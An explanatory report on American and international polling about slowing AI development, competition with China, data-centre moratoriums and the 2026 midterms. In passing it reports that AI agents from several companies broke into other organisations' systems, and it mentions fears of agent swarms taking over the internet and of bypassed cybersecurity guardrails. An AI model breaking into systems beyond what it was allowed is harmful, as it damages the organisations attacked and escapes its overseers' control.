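# Public and expert views on AI and national competitiveness, and the debate over slowing AI at home

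## The dispute and its terms

The central question in the debate over slowing artificial intelligence (AI) at home is whether a country loses ground to rivals if it holds back its own AI companies for the sake of safety, jobs or local communities. Most of the argument takes place in the United States, where the rival discussed is nearly always China. The president, members of Congress and the heads of the largest AI companies have all taken sides.

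The American public seems to be on both sides of the dispute. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), which reports a 2025 Gallup survey, found that 79% of adults thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The two majorities must overlap, so at least 59% of adults hold both views. These views don't necessarily conflict, because a country that slows down loses its lead only if it slows the thing in which it leads. The public debate is careless about identifying both what would slow down and what the lead consists of.

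### What a slowdown slows

A policy can act on an AI model's development, deployment or diffusion. Development means training and improving a model, before and apart from its release. Deployment means releasing it and putting it to use in products, workplaces and public services. Diffusion is the spread of that use through a whole economy. Development can run well ahead of deployment, leaving companies with models that customers cannot yet use. David Sacks, formerly President Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, referred to such models in September 2026, when he told the AI companies that if their unreleased models scared them, they could slow down without anyone's permission (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

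The word "slowdown" covers at least four policies. A government or a company can slow development by delaying or limiting the training of stronger models. It can delay the release of a finished model. It can limit the use of AI in particular sectors or jobs, regardless of the model. Or it can restrict data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run their models. A halt to building data centres limits both development and deployment, but only gradually, because existing centres keep running.

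The best-known proposal covered only a narrow part of AI development. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and that research should go into making existing systems safer and more accurate. Companies could have complied fully and still sold GPT-4 as widely as they liked.

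Pacing would also restrict development, but without stopping it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Under his plan, companies would keep training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) but raise their capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that companies did this. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development, but the same news stories describe both men as supporters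 of slowing down.

Companies have also voluntarily slowed both development and release. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, OpenAI paused development work on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after security incidents, and Meta delayed the release of its Muse agent over safety concerns. Garekar recounts that in June 2026 the US government banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared someone could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. It used export-control law because it had no AI safety law to use.

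One U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, touches all four. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and ensure that new data centres neither raise electricity bills nor harm the environment. The limits on use are the vaguest part, because Congress would decide later how to prevent displacement. The sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office said the bill's purpose was to slow the development of AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

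Other restrictions on data centres would hardly slow AI. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would make state regulators consider whether data centres should bear the cost of the electricity they use, as News From The States reported in *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Such a rule would change who pays for the electricity but need not delay any models. A senator blocked the bill in September for being too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026). Local moratoriums fall in between. More than 100 communities had enacted one by March 2026, by the count of Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, but a company that cannot build in one county may build in another.

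### What it means to lead

In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on Amodei's first essay, Bauschard (2026) asked, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" Politicians seldom answer. Leading can mean having the most capable models (roughly what Gallup asked about), using AI most widely across the economy, or gaining the most military and economic power from either. All three meanings appear in official American policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* says the country must have the most powerful systems and also lead in applying them, because growth and jobs come from a technology's uses. A companion page, the White House's *AI Action Plan*, treats leadership as power, saying that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits.

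A restraint can reduce one kind of lead without affecting another. If only American labs had followed the 2023 letter, they would have lost up to six months of their lead in models, but the use of GPT-4 would have kept spreading. If a law required a human driver in every truck, freight companies would use less AI while the labs trained the same models as before, though over some years the lost sales might reduce what the labs can spend on training. A rule that kept AI out of military command systems would weaken the country's military without affecting its models or its civilian economy.

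That third case has a rough precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany adopted tanks more systematically and had overtaken it by the Second. Britain lost ground in adoption, though no rule had held it back as an inventor. Measuring who has the best model would miss a similar loss in AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what one would need to know to measure the American lead: computing capacity, the quality of Chinese chips, the extent of chip smuggling, the odds that a Chinese project obtains an American model, scores on standard tests, and whether regulation hinders developers in either country. These all bear on models and would show little about how many firms or soldiers use them.

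Some people think the distinction between kinds of competitiveness will soon stop mattering, because the country with the best model would lead in everything else as well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if progress becomes explosive, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that military capability would have to jump suddenly rather than rise gradually, and that the leader would have to be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. If AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up by developing and using it themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a sceptical view that no single step in capability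 is decisive and that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the right weapons, such as drones. Nobody has yet observed the kind of jump Aschenbrenner has in mind, and until someone does, a loss in one kind of competitiveness is poor evidence of a loss in the others.

### The grounds for restraint, and the experts behind them

People want to slow AI for largely unrelated reasons. Some are concerned about safety. In September, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Others fear job losses, and the Senate bill cites the head of Ford, Jim Farley, who expects AI to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Others object to AI's effects on society, such as higher power bills, pollution and water use. A typical AI data centre consumes as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to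 the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). These concerns call for different restraints, since a pause in training would not help a clerk whom an existing model can already replace, and fairer electricity tariffs would not make models safer.

The reply is nearly always the competition argument: slowing AI at home hands the advantage to a rival, so the slowdown fails or backfires. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, opposed the data-centre bill, agreeing with the interior secretary that it amounted to waving a "surrender flag" to China. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that it makes sense only if the lead it produces lasts, safety rules slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the missing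 safeguards take away. Abiri thinks all three are false. The competition argument has some force against a national halt to building data centres, which would limit both the training and the running of models, but almost none against a rule about who pays for the centres' electricity. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill tries to answer the argument by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws.

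Both camps claim expert support, but "expert" is another term that covers very different people. The Senate bill's findings list ten "leading experts and industry leaders" as having warned of catastrophe. Nine run or founded large companies, and the tenth is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. None of them is an economist. The entries for Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg contain no warning, only their plans for warehouse robots and for a data centre the size of Manhattan. Zuckerberg has argued against an industry-wide slowdown.

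AI researchers know how the systems work and fail, but that gives them no special insight into how Beijing would respond to an American pause. Foreign-policy specialists are better placed to judge that, but may know little about training a model. Economists study what happens to jobs and productivity. Forecasters, including the "superforecasters" who have been unusually accurate in prediction tournaments, are practised at putting numbers on uncertain events, but they earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. Company leaders see models that nobody outside has seen, but they also have money at stake. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to lock in an early lead through rules that burden newer rivals. Leaders who play down the risks can also be suspected of self-interest. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia,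 which designs the chips that AI companies buy.

### The course of the dispute

The current dispute began with the pause letter of 22 March 2023. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's directive on AI oversight and ordered a plan to maintain American dominance. The administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and Ford described its focus as American supremacy in a race with China (*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). Later that year the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, which has some 134,000 signatures to date. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on 25 March 2026, and a House version followed on 24 June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces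 House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Also in June, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Amodei called for pacing on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, while Trump called the fears behind it "a hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Chinese experts saw less disagreement, telling the state-run Global Times that both American camps wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating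 ambition*, 2026). In November Amodei published principles for legislation. That month leading House Democrats also called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which had been a major issue in the midterm elections (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

### What the evidence can show

Polls record what people want, and their results depend on wording. Gallup did not ask which safety rules people had in mind, so the 80% may include supporters of quite different laws. A forced-choice question, which makes people pick between safety rules and speed, shows which they prioritize but not how much of one they would give up for the other. Conjoint experiments come closer to measuring that trade-off by having people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. This shows how much each feature affects their choices, though participants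 don't have to live under the policies they choose. None of these methods can show whether a slowdown would make a country lose its lead.

Surveys of experts are similarly limited because they measure expectations rather than outcomes, and their results depend on who the surveyors count as an expert. Researchers use formal models to work out what rival developers or states would do under certain assumptions. These models help identify which assumption the conclusion depends on, but they can't establish whether the United States and China satisfy it.

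Employment data describe what has happened to workers, but they come with a delay, and AI's effect is hard to separate from everything else that affects hiring. Studies of earlier technologies cover cases where the outcome is known, though AI may not resemble them. Abiri notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Test scores can measure the gap between American and Chinese models at a given date, but they do not measure use or power. Recent restraints on AI itself are the most direct evidence, but they are few and mostly brief. A two-week ban on two models is too short to have measurably changed any national lead.

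## American polls on AI's pace and competition with China

Other surveys support Gallup's finding that most Americans want both AI safety rules and more advanced AI than other countries have. Pollsters have since asked Americans how fast AI is moving, how much American leadership matters, and whether they would give up safety rules or leadership if they had to choose. Nearly all the results lean in the same direction, but the percentages vary widely, and much of that variation comes from how the questions were worded.

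### Whether AI is moving too fast

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Across the polls, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop. The pollsters were Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, The Economist with YouGov, and AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a sixth poll, with a result in the same range.

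| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | What the pollster asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is moving too quickly or too slowly | 59% too quickly, 33% right pace, 6% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | Whether AI is "advancing" too quickly or too slowly | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
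| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
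| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast" or "not developing fast enough" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly, 21% right pace, 1% too slowly |

The widest gap is between two similar polls, one by CBS News and one by Quinnipiac. The two pollsters interviewed people about a week apart, and each offered four answers, two of which favored restraint. Quinnipiac found 22 points more support for restraint, while sampling error would explain a gap of only four or five. Quinnipiac's wording gave restraint a reason and an end point, since companies would stop or slow down until someone had evaluated the safety of their systems. Its options to carry on or speed up gave no reason. Stopping accounted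 for 18 of the 22 points, with 30% choosing it in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS News poll. A halt probably sounds less drastic when it ends with a safety check. The two polls may also have reached somewhat different people, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Responses also depend on whether a poll asks if AI is moving too fast or if companies should slow down. In the three polls that asked about pace and published party figures, between 54% and 59% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, but only 41% of Republicans told CBS News that companies should slow down or stop. Democrats showed no such drop. Between 64% and 82% thought AI was moving too fast, and 68% wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some Republicans apparently dislike the pace but don't want American companies to slow down. That would fit the competition argument, which President Trump had made to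 reporters a few days before CBS News began interviewing.

Fox News got the lowest figure of the polls that asked people to judge AI's pace. Its poll was the only one to ask about the use of AI, and it was also the earliest, taken before the summer in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Pew's survey came only a month later, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of wording from that of timing. Pew's 63% looks close to Fox's 59%, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, against 1% of Fox's. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are 75% for Pew and 60% for Fox. Americans may therefore mind the use of AI less than its advance, although this is a single comparison and Fox interviewed only registered voters.

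The summer's incidents seem to have barely changed the overall share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans held this view in early May, as did 71% of registered voters in October. But the gap between the parties grew from five points to 23. In the YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the figures were 82% and 59%. Between those two polls, Amodei called for pacing and Trump rejected it. The size of the shift is uncertain because the party samples are small and YouGov interviewed all adults in the spring but only registered voters in the autumn. Still, the question seems to be becoming partisan.

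Few of these polls ask specifically about the development of frontier AI, which is what a pause would slow. CBS News and Quinnipiac asked about development, while Fox asked about use, meaning deployment and diffusion. The other three polls used "advancing" or "developing", which could refer to better models or to AI's spread through daily life, and many people probably have the second in mind. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, the Associated Press's story on the AP-NORC results as carried by the Los Angeles Times, quotes a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night, and a Utah science teacher who worries about what AI does to children. A pause in training would do little for either of them. AP-NORC's 64% therefore does not measure support for a pause. The closest figures are the 12% and 30% who told CBS News and Quinnipiac,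 respectively, that companies should stop.

### How much leadership matters

Two surveys appear to contradict each other on how important Americans consider US leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of a sample of 2,000, interviewed in spring 2025, rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026 called it extremely or very important.

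RAND and Pew used different thresholds for their headline figures. RAND counted everyone who answered above the midpoint on a scale from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% of respondents said it was "extremely important" for the US to lead the world in developing AI, 21% said "very", 34% "somewhat", 13% "not too" and 9% "not at all". If Pew had counted "somewhat important" as RAND counted a 6, its headline figure would have been 77%. If RAND had counted only the 9s and 10s, its figure would have been just under 45%. A 9 on RAND's scale may not equal "very important" on Pew's, so the match may be partly luck. But both surveys are consistent with about three-quarters of the public attaching some importance to leading and fewer than half attaching a great deal.

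The surveys still differ in how many people chose the very top of the scale, 37% in RAND's and 22% in Pew's. The format of the questions may explain the gap. RAND asked about leadership in "development and use", which is broader than Pew's "developing", and people often pick the end of a numbered scale when they mean "yes, a lot". Or enthusiasm may have faded in the year between the surveys. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

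Age divides Americans on the importance of US leadership in AI more than party or sex does. In the Pew survey, 26% of adults under 30 thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 54% for Republicans and 34% for Democrats (each including people who lean towards the party), 50% for men and 36% for women, and 50% for graduates and 39% for non-graduates. RAND found the same patterns by age and sex, and lower ratings among people with no more than a high-school diploma. Young adults are also the most likely to think AI is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's poll, 70% of those under 30 thought so, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

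RAND's survey asked respondents to rate American leadership in AI by itself, so they could rate it highly without ranking it against other goals. The survey therefore can't support RAND's conclusion that the public appears to want victory in the AI race to be a top national priority. RAND's finding about familiarity with AI is more useful. People who said they knew AI applications well attached more importance to American leadership, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND infers that fear of a Chinese lead comes from general feelings about China rather than from knowledge of AI.

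Few Americans think the US leads China in AI. In June 2026, according to Pew Research Center, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the US was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. Men were more likely than women to put the US ahead (18% to 7%), and Republicans more likely than Democrats (17% to 9%), but more people in all four groups chose China than the US. The year before, Gallup asked how the US compared with other countries, without naming China. Vigers and Lall report that 22% thought the US was falling behind, 12% thought it was moving ahead and 34% thought it was keeping pace. Trump, by contrast, told reporters in September that the US was leading China.

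These beliefs complicate the competition argument, because a warning that the US will lose its lead means little to people who think China is already ahead. They might conclude that the US must hurry to catch up, or that it has nothing left to lose by being careful. None of the published results are broken down by which country respondents think is ahead, so they do not show which reaction is more common.

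### Choosing between safety and speed

Gallup's 2025 forced-choice question produced the most lopsided result, with respondents favoring safety rules by 80% to 9% even if AI developed "more slowly". The parties largely agreed, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans choosing the rules. On a similar question in that year's Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Neither pollster mentioned a rival country, and "more slowly" is a very mild drawback when respondents aren't told what would happen as a result.

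The result barely changed when Fox News mentioned China in a poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. About 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the US, and 2 in 10 preferred "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China". The question mentioned China only as a reason for speed, so voters could choose the careful approach and still assume that the US would stay ahead.

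*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll by Change Research of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. It asked them to choose between keeping the American lead in AI and having stricter rules, even if the US might lose that lead to China. A majority chose stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm got a similar answer in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's AI development. Of all these polls, the one from April 2026 comes closest to putting the competition argument to voters directly. However, since few Americans think the US is ahead, some who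 chose stricter rules may have felt that they were giving up very little.

RMG Research found a much closer split the month before, reported in Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026). It asked 1,000 registered voters online, on 9 and 10 March, which of two risks was greater. Some 43% saw more danger in letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% in "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader", and 23% were not sure. The mention of China may explain part of the difference from Gallup's margin, but so may the word "strict" and the fact that the question was about risks rather than wishes. The question was also hard to follow. More Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) chose limited regulation as the bigger danger, which reverses the usual party pattern and suggests that some people confused the two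 options.

Trump's voters are divided over how fast to develop AI. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), those who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, with 42% putting safety first and 42% wanting AI developed as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54% preferred safe and well-regulated AI even if China then developed it faster. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market.

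In an older survey, America's New Majority Project asked the same question before and after prompting respondents to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The threat clearly changed some minds, but repeating a question can also make people feel that the pollster expects a different answer. Only a survey that randomly varies the wording can measure the effect cleanly.

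Which age group is more cautious also depends on the alternative the pollster offers. When Fox's December poll offered staying ahead of China as the alternative, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose the careful approach. In May 2026, Fox asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose innovation. This time younger voters were less cautious, with 66% of those under 30 choosing protection compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. The most likely explanation is that young voters care about innovation but not much about beating China, which is consistent with Pew's finding that only about a quarter of them think it very important for the US to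 lead.

AP-NORC's September 2026 poll helps explain why respondents keep favoring safety. It asked how important each of several aims should be in the government's approach to AI, without making people choose between them. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting American workers. Most said the same of limiting environmental harm and of economic growth. About half did for technological innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, which is close to the 43% in Pew's poll who rated leadership in AI extremely or very important. Nearly half the public thus cares strongly about competing with China, but more people care strongly about human control and jobs. People with these priorities can tell Gallup that they want the most advanced AI in the world and still choose rules when Gallup makes them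 pick. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that Democrats and Republicans rate human control, workers and innovation about equally but differ over competition and the environment.

People can prefer safety to speed without wanting a halt. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested replies to the argument that America needs data centres to compete with countries like China. A reply that called for slowing or stopping their construction was only four points more popular than unpopular. The margin was 44 points for a reply that accepted new centres, provided they protected consumers and the environment and tech companies paid their fair share. The less popular reply also attacked tech billionaires, so policy may not explain the whole 40-point difference, but the difference is large. Dean Ball, lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan,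 saw a similar preference in Trump voters' answers and told Politico, "They don't actually want to shut the whole thing down."

### How firm the answers are

Many respondents had probably never thought about these questions before being polled. A third of Pew's sample could not say whether China or the US was ahead, and nearly a quarter of RMG's could not choose between its two risks. Such respondents may pick whichever option sounds more responsible, and "safety" and "careful" sound more responsible than "rapid". This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, which differed by 22 points between CBS News and Quinnipiac. It does less to explain why restraint had more support than its alternative in every national poll described here, whichever firm was asking and whether or not China came up. Restraint failed to lead only within subgroups, namely MAGA voters, who split evenly, and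 Republicans in the CBS News poll. If people were answering at random or merely following the wording, some of the questions that stressed China should have produced a majority for speed.

Some poll sponsors want a particular answer. Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), voters chose between David Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to make sure "that things stay safe". They preferred Bessent's view by 71% to 12%, but they may have been reacting more to the wording than to the idea of oversight. The poll also found that 81% agreed the government should be able to delay a model's release, but ARI had asked them to suppose that national-security experts had already found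 the model to be a serious threat. Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence, so it is unclear how many agreed with it mainly because of the pause.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also comes from an advocacy group, but its method is better because it varied the alternatives. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered, and the option of no regulation always lost.

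The sponsors' bias does not explain the overall result. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with keeping America ahead of its rivals, and still found the largest margin in favor of safety rules. Fox News employs one Democratic and one Republican polling firm, and its figures for caution are among the highest. Conversely, a new group launched by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned a poll in September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half of the poll's respondents thought AI was moving too fast, which is lower than any figure Hendrix collected.

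A more serious weakness is that even the polls that name China are vague about what the country would lose. No pollster has told respondents how many months of lead it would give up, or how that would affect their wages, their power bills or the armed forces. "Stricter rules" could mean anything from a week of testing to a ban. People who accept the loss of a lead in the abstract might object to a particular consequence, just as people who want government spending cut often object to particular cuts. The polls are therefore good evidence that the competition argument does not automatically win over the public, but they are a poor guide to how much people would give up for a slowdown.

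### The November 2026 midterms

Voters may also hold these views without caring enough to act on them. In the poll for Bores's group, AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. Just before the midterm elections, an NBC News poll found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and 1% said AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Cygnal's founder called AI "literally the bottom option" in a webinar.

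In NBC News's exit poll, by contrast, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But those voters were asked about data centres by name and could call any number of issues major, whereas a question about the most important issue allows only one answer, usually the cost of living. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres and the cost of living overlap as issues, since voters' chief complaint about data centres is that they could raise electricity prices. The libertarian magazine adds that 3% is still a rise from 2024, when practically nobody would have named data centres. Both kinds of poll are consistent with many voters caring somewhat about data centres and very few ranking them first.

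The local ballots are harder to dismiss because people were voting on something that would happen. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests on data centres. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted the centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

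The ballots are indirect evidence about slowing AI, however. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise or water use may have no view on how fast AI should develop, and may not object to one in the next county. Attitudes to AI do matter to some extent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.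 But voters were not asked to weigh a local data centre against the country's position relative to China.

It is also unclear whether data centres decided who won office. In the August survey, opponents of the centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic traits, but this is a correlation between two opinions measured months before the vote. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a new centre nearby and still voted mostly for Republicans. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against the centres too, which left less to campaign on.

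The issue had a more visible effect on what politicians said. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium. Trump continued to back the centres and, according to Reason, was perhaps the only national politician with anything good to say about them. Reason argues that voters punished his party for this, but concedes that Republicans were unpopular on almost every other issue.

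## Survey experiments and polls in other countries

In survey experiments, researchers randomly vary what people read and then compare the groups' answers. This can show how much a single consideration, such as the fear of losing to China, affects those answers. Polls outside the United States help show whether other publics, including China's, are as wary of AI as Americans are.

### How a conjoint experiment works

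A pollster who wants to know what people care about in the testing of new AI models could ask them to choose between two packages. Each package combines a testing period (one month or six) with a tester (a government agency or the company that built the model), and a computer picks the two packages at random. Someone might choose six months of testing by the company over one month by the agency. From that choice alone, the pollster couldn't tell whether the person wanted longer testing or distrusted the agency.

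After thousands of choices, the pollster can compare all the six-month packages with all the one-month packages. The computer drew the features at random, so agencies and companies appear about equally often in both groups and don't skew the comparison. If people picked six-month packages 58% of the time and one-month packages 42% of the time, the 16-point gap is due to the length of the test. If they picked agency packages 52% of the time and company packages 48%, they also cared who did the testing, but only a quarter as much. Respondents never have to say whether they are for or against safety, so it is harder for them to give whichever answer sounds responsible.

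### Safety and innovation in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used this design in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent judged nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen technological innovation in AI or people's safety against AI harms, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

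People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This gap was about four times as large as their preference for governments over firms, or for international over national rules, and it held in all three fields. It somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, which pulls the averages towards 50%. Where the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time.

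Even so, the 60% to 40% margin is much narrower than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The other two features gave people something else to base their choice on. Inattention probably narrowed the margin too, since about four in ten respondents failed an attention check, and random choices pull the result towards an even split. The preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who passed. The experiment also left out rival countries, so it cannot show how much of a national lead people would give up.

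The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, meaning that if there were no real preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100). It was significant without the weights that adjust each sample to match the population. Chinese respondents may lean slightly towards safety, but the evidence is inconclusive.

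The preference for safety varied more with perceived risk than with politics. Before the experiment, respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Those on the risk side preferred safety more strongly than those on the opportunity side, as did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference, but the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. These are correlations, because the researchers could not assign beliefs or incomes at random.

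Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the US, about six military uses of AI. They expected support to be lower among people who saw more risk in AI, but it was higher. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but necessary, which is close to the reasoning behind the competition argument. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia more were also more supportive. But the strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial. The least popular use in every country was lethal force without human control.

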